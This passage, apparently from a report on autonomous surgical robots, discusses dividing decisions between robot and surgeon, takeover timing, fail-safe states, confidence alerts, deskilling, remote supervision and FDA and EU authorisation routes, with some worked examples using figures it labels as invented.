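A third group would divide the decisions between AI and doctors. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing AI help only when they are unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest giving AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. In their 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work this way in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

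Dividing cases between the robot and the surgeon according to the robot's confidence is risky because the robot can be confident and wrong about anatomy it has never encountered. Dividing the work by type of decision avoids relying on that confidence. The example allocation below, for gallbladder removal, assumes a robot that has proved better than the hospital's surgeons at identifying the duct and placing clips.

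| Decision | Who prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Patient, advised by the surgeon | It depends on what the patient wants |
| Which tube is the cystic duct | Neither, until they agree | A mistake is disastrous, and more evidence is available |
| Where to place each clip on the duct | Robot | The task is precise, and people can measure the result |
| Whether to stop | Surgeon, until the clip starts to close | A needless pause costs little |
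| Whether to open the abdomen | Surgeon | It depends on the whole patient and the team |

The committee should settle the boundaries of the robot's authority beforehand and write them into the delegation, because somebody will dispute a case near any boundary, and the operating room is a bad place to argue about authority.

Requiring the robot and surgeon to agree on the duct may be better than giving either the final say. In the invented test of 300 recordings, the surgeon alone would have made 24 mistakes and the robot alone 12. If they stop whenever they disagree, and further checks always resolve the disagreement correctly, only the six cases in which both chose the same wrong tube remain. They would pause 24 times, or once in every 12 or 13 operations. The rule needs a third source of evidence and enough time to use it. When an artery is bleeding there may be neither, so the delegation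 has to specify whose judgment prevails.

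## Supervising the robot and taking back control

A surgeon who is allowed to stop the robot also needs enough time to do it. A simple test shows whether a step allows that time.

### The time test

Supervision protects the patient only if the surgeon can notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm becomes irreversible. A tool that moves at 5 mm a second towards a blood vessel 10 mm away will reach it in two seconds. If the surgeon needs longer than that, the protection has to be built into the robot. The condition is

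time to notice + time to understand + time to act < (d − s) / v,

where d is the distance to the vessel, v is the tool's speed, and s is how far the tool still travels after the stop command. If s is 1 mm, the surgeon has 1.8 seconds instead of two. The time to notice begins when the tool goes off course, even if nothing looks wrong on the screen yet.

Nobody seems to have measured how long surgeons take to regain control from a robot that was operating by itself. Nagy and Haidegger call time the most crucial factor in a handover, but note that studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers. The closest figures come from drivers of automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in emergencies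 and more slowly when they had been doing something else.

An average response time doesn't show the slowest responses, which are the most likely to hurt a patient. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites non-urgent takeovers in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to regain control, with some much slower than most. A hospital that times its own surgeons should therefore look at the slowest few in every hundred attempts.

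In simulated surgery at Leipzig's university hospital, 14 medical students and new doctors drilled into an artificial skull behind the ear and pressed a pedal whenever they heard a tone. They took 0.63 seconds to respond at rest and 1.15 seconds while drilling with a navigation system that could stop the drill. They only had to respond to a tone they were expecting, so a surgeon who has to work out what has gone wrong would probably need longer.

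| Response | Time | Distance travelled at 5 mm a second | Speed at which 10 mm gives enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal while drilling | 1.15 seconds | 5.8 mm | 8.7 mm a second |
| Average takeover by a driver | 2.72 seconds | 13.6 mm | 3.7 mm a second |
| Slowest non-urgent takeover by a driver | 25.7 seconds | 128.5 mm | 0.4 mm a second |

Slowing the tool from 5 to 3.5 mm a second would be enough for the average driver but not for the slowest, who would need it to move at 0.4 mm a second. Few surgeons would accept a robot that slow.

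After stopping the robot, the surgeon may still have to change instruments, clear the view and work out what the robot has already done. That can take minutes, so the committee has to apply the test again, comparing how long the surgeon needs before continuing with how long the tissue can safely be left. A half-milled knee can be left for minutes, but a bleeding artery can't, even if the surgeon stopped the robot instantly.

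### Protections built into the robot

Robots can react much faster than their supervisors. According to Battaglia and colleagues, a robot's control loop usually runs at 100 to 1,000 cycles a second. Even at 100 cycles a second, a tool moving at 5 mm a second travels only 0.05 mm between cycles. Detecting the danger and braking take longer than one cycle, but a robot that did both within a tenth of a second would still stop within half a millimetre.

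The robot can use this speed to enforce a forbidden zone, a region that its software keeps the tool out of. The navigation system in the Leipzig experiment did this by stopping the hand-held drill at the edge of the permitted area. Each of the 14 participants operated once with the system and once without it. Three injured a large vein without it, and none injured anything with it. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, but the system was designed to prevent such injuries.

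The drill also stopped for technical reasons, such as when the camera lost sight of it, and participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. The average operation took 100 minutes with the system and 64 without it, and participants found working with the system much more frustrating. If a robot often stops unnecessarily, its supervisor may also learn to restart it without checking why it stopped.

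A forbidden zone is only as accurate as the robot's map of the anatomy. If the registration can be wrong by 1 mm, the bone can move 1 mm unnoticed, and the tool needs 0.5 mm to stop, the zone has to extend at least 2.5 mm beyond the artery. Soft tissue that moves 3 mm with each breath, like the phantoms in the STAR trial, would raise that margin to 5.5 mm unless the robot tracked the movement. A 5.5 mm margin would cover a target 4 mm from the artery, so the robot could not operate on it.

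Limits on force don't depend on a map, so they can keep a gripper from tearing tissue even if the robot has misjudged where the tissue is. But a sharp blade or an electric current can cut an artery with hardly any force. Limits on speed give the surgeon more time to step in. If the robot slows from 5 to 2 mm a second for the last 10 mm, the surgeon has five seconds instead of two. Each approach then takes three seconds longer, which adds ten minutes to an operation with 200 approaches.

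A pause before an irreversible step helps more than either limit, because the surgeon can look for as long as the tissue can safely be left. The robot shouldn't continue automatically when a countdown ends, because a distracted surgeon would then approve the cut by doing nothing.

The robot also needs a safe state to enter after a fault, one in which the patient can wait until somebody takes over. The right safe state, like the right response to a stop command, depends on the step of the procedure.

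| Safe state | Where it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | A cutter with a clear way out | The instrument is holding tissue and tears it |
| Hold still | A gripper on tissue that isn't moving | The patient breathes and the tissue moves against the instrument |
| Keep pressure on | An instrument closing a bleeding vessel | The robot holds its position instead of its force, and the pressure changes as the tissue moves |

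The safe state a robot enters after a failure must not rely on the part that failed. A robot that uses its camera to find the way out can't withdraw safely when the camera fails, and a motor can't keep pressing on a vessel without power. When testers disconnect a camera or cut the power, they should record how long the simulated patient could have waited for help.

### Handover when confidence is low

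Some designs would have the robot prompt the surgeon to take over before anything goes wrong. *Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues, 2022), a patent owned by IX Innovation, describes software that gives its next action a confidence score. If the score is too low, the software prompts the surgeon to take control. If the score is high enough, it tells the surgeon its next action and runs a separate check on whether that action is safe. The software learns from recorded operations and can alert the surgeon when it has too little training data to continue. A patent doesn't have to prove that an invention works well, so this one is useful only as a clear description of the idea.

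A robot can also respond to low confidence gradually. Colan and colleagues describe an assistant robot, tested on phantoms, that adjusts its speed according to confidence thresholds. Wang and colleagues propose an endoscopy assistant that would tighten the limits on its own movements as its uncertainty grew. Slowing down first warns the surgeon and gives them more time to react, without interrupting the operation whenever the robot's confidence dips.

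Wang and colleagues also suggest showing more of the software's reasoning when its confidence is low. This could delay a surgeon who has to act at once. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reports that drivers were slower to grab the wheel when an explanation came with the request. In another driving experiment, people given more warning reacted more slowly but drove better afterwards. There are no equivalent surgical results, but a sensible design would enter the safe state first, name the problem in a few words, and leave the explanation until the surgeon has time to read it.

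None of this helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. If the main bile duct runs where the cystic duct usually does, a robot never trained on such a case might label it the cystic duct with 98% confidence. It would then clip the main bile duct without prompting the surgeon to take over. The separate safety check might not prevent this either, because placing a clip is safe if the duct is the right one.

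Confidence alerts can make supervision worse if surgeons come to rely on them. Suppose a surgeon who watches closely catches 60% of the robot's errors. After alerts are added, the surgeon handles every alert correctly but watches less closely the rest of the time, and catches only 20% of the errors that the alerts miss. If the alerts flag a fraction *a* of all errors, the fraction that gets through is 0.8 × (1 − *a*), compared with 0.4 before. The alerts therefore have to flag at least half of all errors to leave the patient no worse off. These percentages are invented, but a committee can ask the manufacturer for the real value of *a*. It can't work that out from an average confidence score.

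Raising the confidence threshold flags more errors but also interrupts more correct actions. A better remedy is a check that doesn't depend on the same software, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts or a measurement that must fall within a known range. When testers try the robot on unusual anatomy, they should also count the serious errors it makes with high confidence.

### Staying alert

A supervising surgeon can look at the screen without following the operation. Following it requires situation awareness, the engineering term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Nagy and Haidegger warn that this awareness may decline while the robot works, so the surgeon would be least prepared when a handover comes.

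The Leipzig experiment weakly supports this worry. The researchers interrupted the operation and asked participants about the anatomy they had just exposed. Participants answered an average of 1.0 of three questions correctly with the navigation system, compared with 1.64 without it. But they judged their distance from the important structures about equally well in both conditions, and there was no clear difference on the other two measures. The participants were novices who were still holding the drill, so the results are limited evidence about an experienced surgeon who only watches.

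Better evidence is scarce because few researchers have looked for it. Colan and colleagues excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers reported nothing about the people using the robot. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* used a da Vinci console to study handover, but the task was driving. Its 15 participants, all licensed drivers, took over a simulated car after true and false alarms. The researchers chose the console because it limits the driver's view.

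A hospital could use this method to test how well surgeons supervise the robot. During a simulated operation, the trainer freezes the robot, blanks the screen and asks the surgeon where the tool is, what the robot will do next and which structure is closest. The trainer also makes the robot drift off course at unannounced moments and measures the time from the start of the drift to the surgeon's response. Twenty trials per surgeon would be better evidence of this skill than a certificate of attendance. Surgeons expect trouble in a simulator, so their response times will probably be shorter than in a real operation.

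Rules can also protect the surgeon's attention. The surgeon shouldn't dictate notes, take calls or teach during a delegated step that relies on supervision. If the step is too long for anyone to concentrate throughout, the committee should shorten it or rely on the built-in protections instead.

### Losing the skill to take over

Surgeons who seldom do a step by hand may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a flexible camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after, the rate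 was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it.

A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The researchers compared two periods in one country without assigning anyone at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

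| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, that group did about as well after using the AI as before. The trial is reassuring but doesn't settle the question. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The AI didn't help the experienced group, who may therefore have relied on it too little to lose any skill. For that group, the trial's margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

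A second Leipzig experiment also found little harm. After five practice sessions, 21 medical students drilled without the navigation system, and none caused an injury, whether or not they had trained with it. The 213 German surgeons who answered a survey thought navigation systems might erode the skills only of inexperienced colleagues, but people are poor judges of their own decline.

The endoscopists in these studies still steered the camera, and the students still held the drill. A surgeon whose robot mills every knee stops practising the cut altogether, so the loss of skill could be greater than in any of these studies. Nagy and Haidegger add that lost skill is most dangerous when the robot seldom fails. If a surgeon has to take over in one operation in 200, someone who does 50 a year will take over about once every four years.

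Surgeons can stay in practice by doing some operations by hand, but this can harm patients if the robot is better. Suppose a department replaces 300 knees a year and does 30 of them by hand for practice. If serious errors occur in 2% of operations done by hand and 1% of those done by the robot, the practice causes an extra 0.3 serious errors a year. If surgeons have to take over in 10% of the other 270 operations, as happened in Singapore, there are 27 takeovers a year. The practice then prevents more serious errors than it causes if it lowers the rate of such errors in those takeovers by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

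If surgeons take over in one of every 200 operations, the same practice would have to lower the error rate by 22 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is hard to believe. Practising by hand on patients therefore makes sense when takeovers are common, or when the robot is no better than the surgeon, as Kim, Yoon and Park found for knee operations in Seoul. Otherwise, the department should use simulation for practice.

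The simulation should begin where the robot would stop, with the femur half milled and the pins and frame still in place. Four half-day sessions a year for six surgeons would take 12 surgeon-days, and the department would also have to pay for the bone models. Rotating surgeons between robotic and manual lists takes less time, but everyone gains experience with the robot more slowly. A small department may not have enough cases to keep any surgeon skilled at both.

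### At the table, at a console or in another hospital

A surgeon at the operating table can see the whole patient, hear the team and reach the wound. This helps a lot in bone surgery, where the surgeon takes over with hand tools. It helps less in keyhole surgery, because the surgeon may first have to remove robot arms that are in the way.

A surgeon at a console can take over the robot's instruments without getting up, as long as the robot still works. But *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons can become so immersed in the console that they lose track of the room, particularly while they are learning. From the console they can't see the patient, the robot's arms or the team clearly, and the arms often collide with the patient or the assistant. The bedside staff may also disengage because they have less to do. A surgeon supervising from a console therefore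 needs a named colleague at the table who watches the arms, has authority to stop the robot and can deal with an emergency until the surgeon arrives. Surgeons who have worked as the bedside assistant understand that job better.

Supervision from another hospital adds a delay. If the image arrives 0.2 seconds late and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds, a tool moving at 5 mm a second travels an extra 2 mm. Those 0.4 seconds are short compared with the several seconds a person may need to respond. The delay matters more if the surgeon has to operate remotely on moving tissue. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* describes practice tasks on a platform that moved with an amplitude of 1 cm, 12 times a minute, about the breathing rate of a resting adult. If the movement was smooth, the platform reached almost 13 mm a second, so an image 0.2 seconds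 old could show the target 2.5 mm from its real position.

Losing the connection is worse than a delay. Roh and colleagues propose that the robot either continue the operation or "minimally manage the patient" until the connection returns. If the robot continues, it operates with more autonomy during a network fault than anyone approved for an ordinary case. The delegation should allow this only for named steps that the robot has shown it can finish unsupervised. During any other step, the robot should go to its safe state and somebody in the room should take charge.

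Patients may not accept a distant supervisor either. In the interviews reported in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot operated. They wanted someone with medical knowledge there to respond to changes and step in.

### One surgeon watching several robots

Having one surgeon supervise three robots could relieve a shortage of surgeons, but the surgeon can't watch three operations closely at once. The arrangement therefore relies on each robot to detect its own problems and wait safely for help, and it fails whenever a robot makes an error it doesn't detect.

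Even robots that always signal for help may have to wait for the surgeon. If each of three robots needs the surgeon 5% of the time, independently of the others, there is about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) that at least one of the other two already needs the surgeon when a robot signals. With five robots, the chance is about 19%. The signals may also cluster, because operations that start together reach their difficult steps together. A hospital can stagger the start times and keep a second surgeon on call, although the second surgeon reduces the saving.

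When one surgeon supervises several robots, the time test has to include how long a robot may wait for the surgeon. If the surgeon may be busy elsewhere for ten minutes, every safe state has to protect the patient for longer than that. A robot harvesting hair follicles could easily stop and wait safely, and one milling bone might be able to. A robot clipping an artery couldn't, so the surgeon should give that step undivided attention while the other robots pause.

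### When nobody on site could finish the operation

Some hospitals have nobody who could complete the procedure, a problem that ARPA-H's stroke programme is trying to address. A remote specialist may be able to redirect the robot, but can't take over by hand if it breaks down. The local team can still learn to stop the robot, withdraw the device if that is safe, control bleeding and prepare the patient for transfer.

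The permission should identify the point after which stopping leaves the patient worse off than if the operation had never begun. In a thrombectomy, that point might come when the device first grips the clot. Until then, the team can withdraw and send the patient to a specialist, having lost only time. The robot should pause just before that point while the team checks that the connection works, the specialist is watching and an ambulance or helicopter is available.

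Whether to start at all depends on what else the patient could get. Imagine that 45% of patients recover well if the robot finishes, 10% if it fails with nobody to rescue the operation, and 30% if they travel to a specialist instead. If the robot finishes with probability p, using it is better when

0.45p + 0.10(1 − p) > 0.30,

which means that p has to exceed about 57%. If the specialist is closer and 40% of transferred patients recover well, the robot has to finish in about 86% of cases. The numbers are invented, but the required reliability clearly depends on the distance to the nearest specialist.

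A patient who needs a new knee can wait and travel to another hospital, so a hospital with no surgeon who can finish a knee replacement by hand has no good reason to let a robot start one.

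## Getting a regulator's permission for one procedure

A manufacturer can't sell a surgical robot until a regulator has accepted it for stated uses. Those uses are the closest legal equivalent to a delegation, but they are usually less precise than a hospital committee needs.

### What an authorisation covers

In the United States, the manufacturer states the device's intended use (its general purpose) and its indications for use (the patients, conditions or operations it is for). The FDA then judges the evidence for those uses.

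The indications can be broad or narrow. In November 2026, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had extended clearance of its teleoperated robot, Hugo, from urology to general surgery. The new clearance covers all general surgery in the upper abdomen, from gallbladder removal to gastric bypass, but only two operations in the lower abdomen: appendectomy and inguinal hernia repair. By contrast, SS Innovations' first American application for its SSi Mantra robot covers only gallbladder removal (SS Innovations, 2026).

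A committee has to read the instructions for use to find out who does what during an operation, since a list of operations doesn't establish this. The instructions should state who approves the plan, who has to be in the room and when the team must stop the robot. The committee can then enter the answers in a table of functions and steps, like the ones for the knee and the gallbladder, and ask the manufacturer about any cells it can't fill in.

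Some people would prefer the FDA to authorise functions instead of operations. At an FDA meeting in 2015, industry and physicians wanted the agency to treat robots like any other surgical tool, according to The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). The FDA might then clear a robot to cut and clip soft tissue and leave the choice of operation to the surgeon. This makes sense for teleoperation, because a surgeon who can clip one duct safely can usually work out how to clip another. But software trained on gallbladders may not work on the vessels of a kidney, so the approach is less suitable for a robot that decides where the clip goes. A function such as keeping the camera on an instrument might carry over between operations, but the manufacturer should have to show that it does.

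### Using the robot outside its authorised uses

American law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a purpose the FDA hasn't authorised, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer isn't allowed to promote that use. The hospital can forbid it, and the surgeon may find it harder to defend if the patient is injured.

Off-label use is riskier when the robot has more autonomy. A surgeon who uses a teleoperated robot for an unlisted operation still guides every movement. But if a manufacturer tested its bone-milling robot only on first-time knee replacements, and a surgeon lets it prepare a knee that already has an implant, the patient depends on software that nobody has tested for that task. A hospital could reasonably permit the off-label teleoperation after review and ban the off-label milling outside a clinical study.

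The way the robot is used can also fall outside the FDA's permission, even when the operation is on the list. A surgeon gives the robot more authority than the FDA considered by leaving the room while it mills the femur, against the manufacturer's instructions. A hospital does the same by switching off a required pause. A rule that bans only off-label operations would not cover either case.

A hospital that wants to study a new use in patients may need an investigational device exemption (IDE), the FDA's permission to test a device that poses a significant risk. The most public dispute over this requirement concerns teleoperated robots in breast surgery. FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* warns patients that nobody has established the robots' safety and effectiveness in mastectomy, or in preventing or treating breast cancer. It advises patients to ask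 surgeons about their training, experience and results.

The dispute centres on the length of follow-up. Thirty days is long enough to detect most bleeding and infections, but not to find out whether a cancer has returned. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, pointed out that the warning applies only to mastectomy, and not to operations for which 30 days of follow-up is the established requirement. The company also had an FDA-approved investigational device exemption (IDE) study of preventive mastectomy under way.

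FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* objects to the warning. The agency wants studies of new uses to include long-term follow-up for cancer, rules for stopping early and regular reports. The blog calls these demands onerous and suggests they are why manufacturers haven't sought clearance for cancer operations. The burden is real, and for a teleoperated robot one can argue that the surgeon matters more than the machine. That argument is much weaker for a robot that chooses where to cut around a tumour. If a company seeks permission to remove kidney tumours autonomously based on 30-day results, a committee should ask how many patients had cancer left behind.

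### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most surgical robots are in class II, for moderate risk. Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, sets out the main routes to permission in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026).

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer has to show | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
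| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | da Vinci, TSolution One, ARTAS, Hugo |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate, but there is no similar device | General rules, plus special ones written for this type of device where needed, are enough to control the risk | AquaBeam, Anovo, Virtuoso |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is high-risk | The device itself is safe and effective, usually on the evidence of clinical trials | Lasers that reshape the cornea |

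In a 510(k), the manufacturer compares its new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the evidence must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA then "clears" the device. It "approves" a device only after a PMA, so calling a cleared robot "FDA-approved" overstates its regulatory status.

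Some companies test a device in patients before the FDA decides on its 510(k). Think Surgical ran its 115-patient knee trial before the FDA cleared the TSolution One for knees. SS Innovations completed a study in patients after the FDA asked for more information about the Mantra, and the company expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. But the FDA can clear a device through a 510(k) on bench tests alone, which is why so many of the robots in Lee and colleagues' count had no clinical data.

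With a De Novo request, the manufacturer asks the FDA to create a new device type, which can be quite specific. McGuire's *Virtuoso Surgical nabs FDA authorization for robotic bladder lesions system* describes one for robotic instruments that pass through an endoscope to operate inside the body's natural channels. In September 2026, the FDA published another classification, for a "cooperative powered surgical assist device" in ear, nose and throat surgery. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate, and later manufacturers can use the shorter 510(k) route.

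The FDA classifies a device by its purpose and risk, so autonomy affects the route to market only when it changes one of those. The autonomous TSolution One and the teleoperated da Vinci both came to market through a 510(k), while a laser that reshapes the cornea needs premarket approval (PMA).

Adding autonomy can nevertheless change a device's class, and Agler warns manufacturers that a class II device may then need a PMA. The new risks she lists include the machine acting on an error before anyone can interrupt it, automation bias, and the loss of situation awareness. She suggests reducing them through bench, animal and clinical studies, algorithm validation, and human factors testing, which examines how people use the device and where they make mistakes. She gives no threshold at which a class II robot becomes class III, so a manufacturer has to ask the FDA, which it can do before applying.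 The FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days.

A humanitarian exemption also exists for devices that treat conditions affecting fewer than 8,000 Americans a year. The manufacturer has to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. A robot for a rare operation on newborns might qualify, but the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding would not, because far too many Americans are eligible for a thrombectomy.

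### How small changes can add autonomy

Each cleared device can become a predicate for another, so a robot can end up very different from the device that the FDA first examined. Anovo, a robot for gynaecological surgery through the vagina, shows how this begins. The FDA granted its De Novo request in February 2021 for a version with a grasper. According to Innolitics, the company then used that version as the predicate for curved scissors and for a hook that cuts with electric current. This was a sensible use of the process, because the rest of the robot stayed the same and the surgeon still controlled every movement, but the new instruments cut tissue, whereas the original only held it.

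Software can change in the same way. Innolitics lists electrical safety tests and software verification among the evidence in the manufacturer's 510(k) for the Smart Node, an addition to the Senhance robot. Such tests can show that new software works as designed, but not whether a surgeon who relies on it will notice when it is wrong.

The FDA has already cleared some autonomous functions through 510(k)s. Moon Surgical's Maestro uses machine learning to recognise instruments on the screen, and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument centred. Agler contrasts it with Covidien software that has a similar ability to track instruments but only marks where one has left the picture. Autonomous movement is easy to accept for a camera, because the surgeon can move it back.

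The prostate waterjet is a more important case. AquaBeam came to market through a De Novo request, supported by the WATER trial. Its successor, Hydros, has software that helps draw the outline of the tissue to be removed. Hydros was cleared through a 510(k), so the FDA judged the robot's new role in planning by comparing the device with an existing one.

An invented example shows how far the process could go with a robot that helps to clip the cystic duct.

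| Change | What the robot newly does | What the surgeon still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows suggested clip positions | Chooses a position, moves the applier and closes the clip |
| 2 | Moves the applier to the chosen position | Chooses the position and closes the clip |
| 3 | Closes the clip | Chooses the position and approves the closing |
| 4 | Chooses the position and closes the clip after a countdown | Objects in time, if necessary |

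Each change may look modest compared with the previous version, but the increases in error can add up. If surgeons misplace 1% of clips by hand, and each new version is allowed an error rate up to half a percentage point above its predecessor's, the robot could misplace 3% of clips after four changes and still have passed every comparison. It is unlikely that every version would be as much worse as the rules allow, but these comparisons would not reveal it if it happened. Measuring the total change requires comparing the fourth version directly with surgeons who place clips by hand.

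The FDA could decide that the third or fourth change raises a different question of safety, because a surgeon who only approves or objects may fail to catch an error. It could then refuse the 510(k) and require a De Novo request or a PMA. But the manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a new submission. It must file one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Otherwise, the manufacturer keeps a record of its reasons for not filing.

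To protect itself, a committee can ask the manufacturer to list the robot's predicate devices, back to the most recent one that had a clinical trial, and the functions that have passed from surgeon to robot since then. If that trial tested a robot that only suggested clip positions, it isn't evidence for a robot that closes the clips.

### The draft guidance of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article from Medmarc, which insures device manufacturers. According to Kelly, the draft's topics include delay and stability, control of the instruments' movement and position, the surgeon's view, wireless technology,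 cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

The draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, catheter robots that place devices in the body, and remote teleoperation, which it defines as using a console outside the patient's operating room. According to Medmarc, the FDA says some of the recommendations may still be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems.

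Because of the exclusion, the draft only partly covers robots that are teleoperated in most steps and autonomous in one, such as a da Vinci with software that places clips. A manufacturer could follow the draft for the arms and the console, but would still have to work out with the FDA how to test the clipping. The draft doesn't cover a stroke robot of the kind ARPA-H is funding, because it excludes both catheter robots and autonomous robots.

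Much of the draft's engineering advice should also apply to autonomous robots, which still need to stop quickly on command and control their instruments accurately. But the topics Kelly lists come from surgery in which a surgeon moves the instruments. They don't include how good the robot's plans are, how often surgeons catch a bad one, or how long a surgeon needs to take over. A company could meet every recommendation for teleoperation and still have no evidence on those points, so a committee shouldn't treat compliance with the draft as proof that an autonomous step is safe.

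The draft guidance may still change. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. Targeted News Service lists a letter of 23 November 2026 from the Advanced Medical Technology Association, the device industry's trade body, which wants the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive. More flexibility would help with unusual designs but make it harder for a hospital to compare two robots, because their manufacturers might run different tests. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance wouldn't bind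 manufacturers as a regulation does.

### The December workshop

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft leaves out. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and the general public to share their experience to help the agency weigh benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the workshop will cover terminology, the main technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including policy for robots still in development.

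Of these issues, terminology could have the largest practical effect. If the FDA set different requirements for levels 3 and 4, a manufacturer could choose which to meet by using either Yang and colleagues' scale or Lee and colleagues'. Definitions based on functions would avoid this, because it is much easier to check whether the robot or the surgeon selects the plan than to determine the robot's level.

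Discussing autonomy and remote operation separately would also help, although the workshop combines them. A surgeon who controls every movement from 500 km away depends on the network, while a robot that clips a duct beside its supervising surgeon depends on its own decisions. The two problems overlap only when a connection fails and the robot has to act by itself.

In its discussion paper for the 2015 meeting, reproduced by FDAnews (2015), the FDA already anticipated that "fully autonomous robotic surgical technology may be developed for untold uses". No detailed account of the discussion at the 2026 workshop seems to have appeared yet, and a workshop doesn't change any rules. Until the FDA issues guidance on autonomous robots, each manufacturer has to negotiate its own tests with the agency, and a hospital can't assume that two authorised robots met the same standard.

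### Permission for future updates

Manufacturers improve machine-learning software by retraining it, and a new submission for every update would be slow. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the manufacturer will test each change and what result counts as a pass. If the manufacturer stays within the plan, it can release the update without a new submission. The FDA already has a class of image-measuring software for radiology whose name includes "predetermined change control plan".

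Congress also required a later 510(k) to use as its predicate the version that the FDA authorised, not one that the manufacturer updated under such a plan. A manufacturer therefore can't make a series of small updates under the plan and then use the resulting version as the baseline for its next 510(k).

In its guidance on AI software, the FDA advises manufacturers to keep planned changes within the device's intended use and to make them specific enough to test. The guidance leaves open how much autonomy a surgical robot could gain through such changes, so the following judgements about a knee robot are only a reasonable reading of it.

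| Planned change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the bones more accurately after training on more scans | Probably | The functions stay the same, and the manufacturer can measure the accuracy |
| Plan for more severely deformed knees | Perhaps | The task is the same, but the operating envelope grows |
| Mill without the surgeon's approval of the plan | Probably not | The robot takes over the selection of the plan |
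| Prepare a hip as well | No | It is a different operation |

A manufacturer might design a plan under which the robot gains autonomy in stages. For example, the robot could need approval before each clip until it had proposed 1,000 positions in a row without a serious error, after which it would no longer need approval. This plan has some appeal because the manufacturer would have to commit to a test before seeing the results, and patients' operations would provide stronger evidence than any bench test can.

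But to justify removing the surgeon's approval, the manufacturer would have to count the robot's errors before surgeons correct them. If surgeons correct the bad proposals, 1,000 safe clips show only that the robot and the surgeon are safe together. Even 1,000 good proposals would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. They wouldn't show how well surgeons watch for trouble once they no longer approve each clip, which needs its own human factors test. A new submission is therefore the better route for any change that moves a function from the surgeon to the robot, while a change control plan suits improvements to functions the robot already performs.

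A hospital committee that has approved one version should require the manufacturer to announce each update beforehand, and should be able to refuse the update or delay it while staff repeat the local tests.

### The European rules

To sell a surgical robot in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, it gets one by satisfying a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the design, the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system for a stated intended purpose. As in the United States, that purpose defines what the manufacturer may sell the robot for, while national law largely governs what doctors may do with it.

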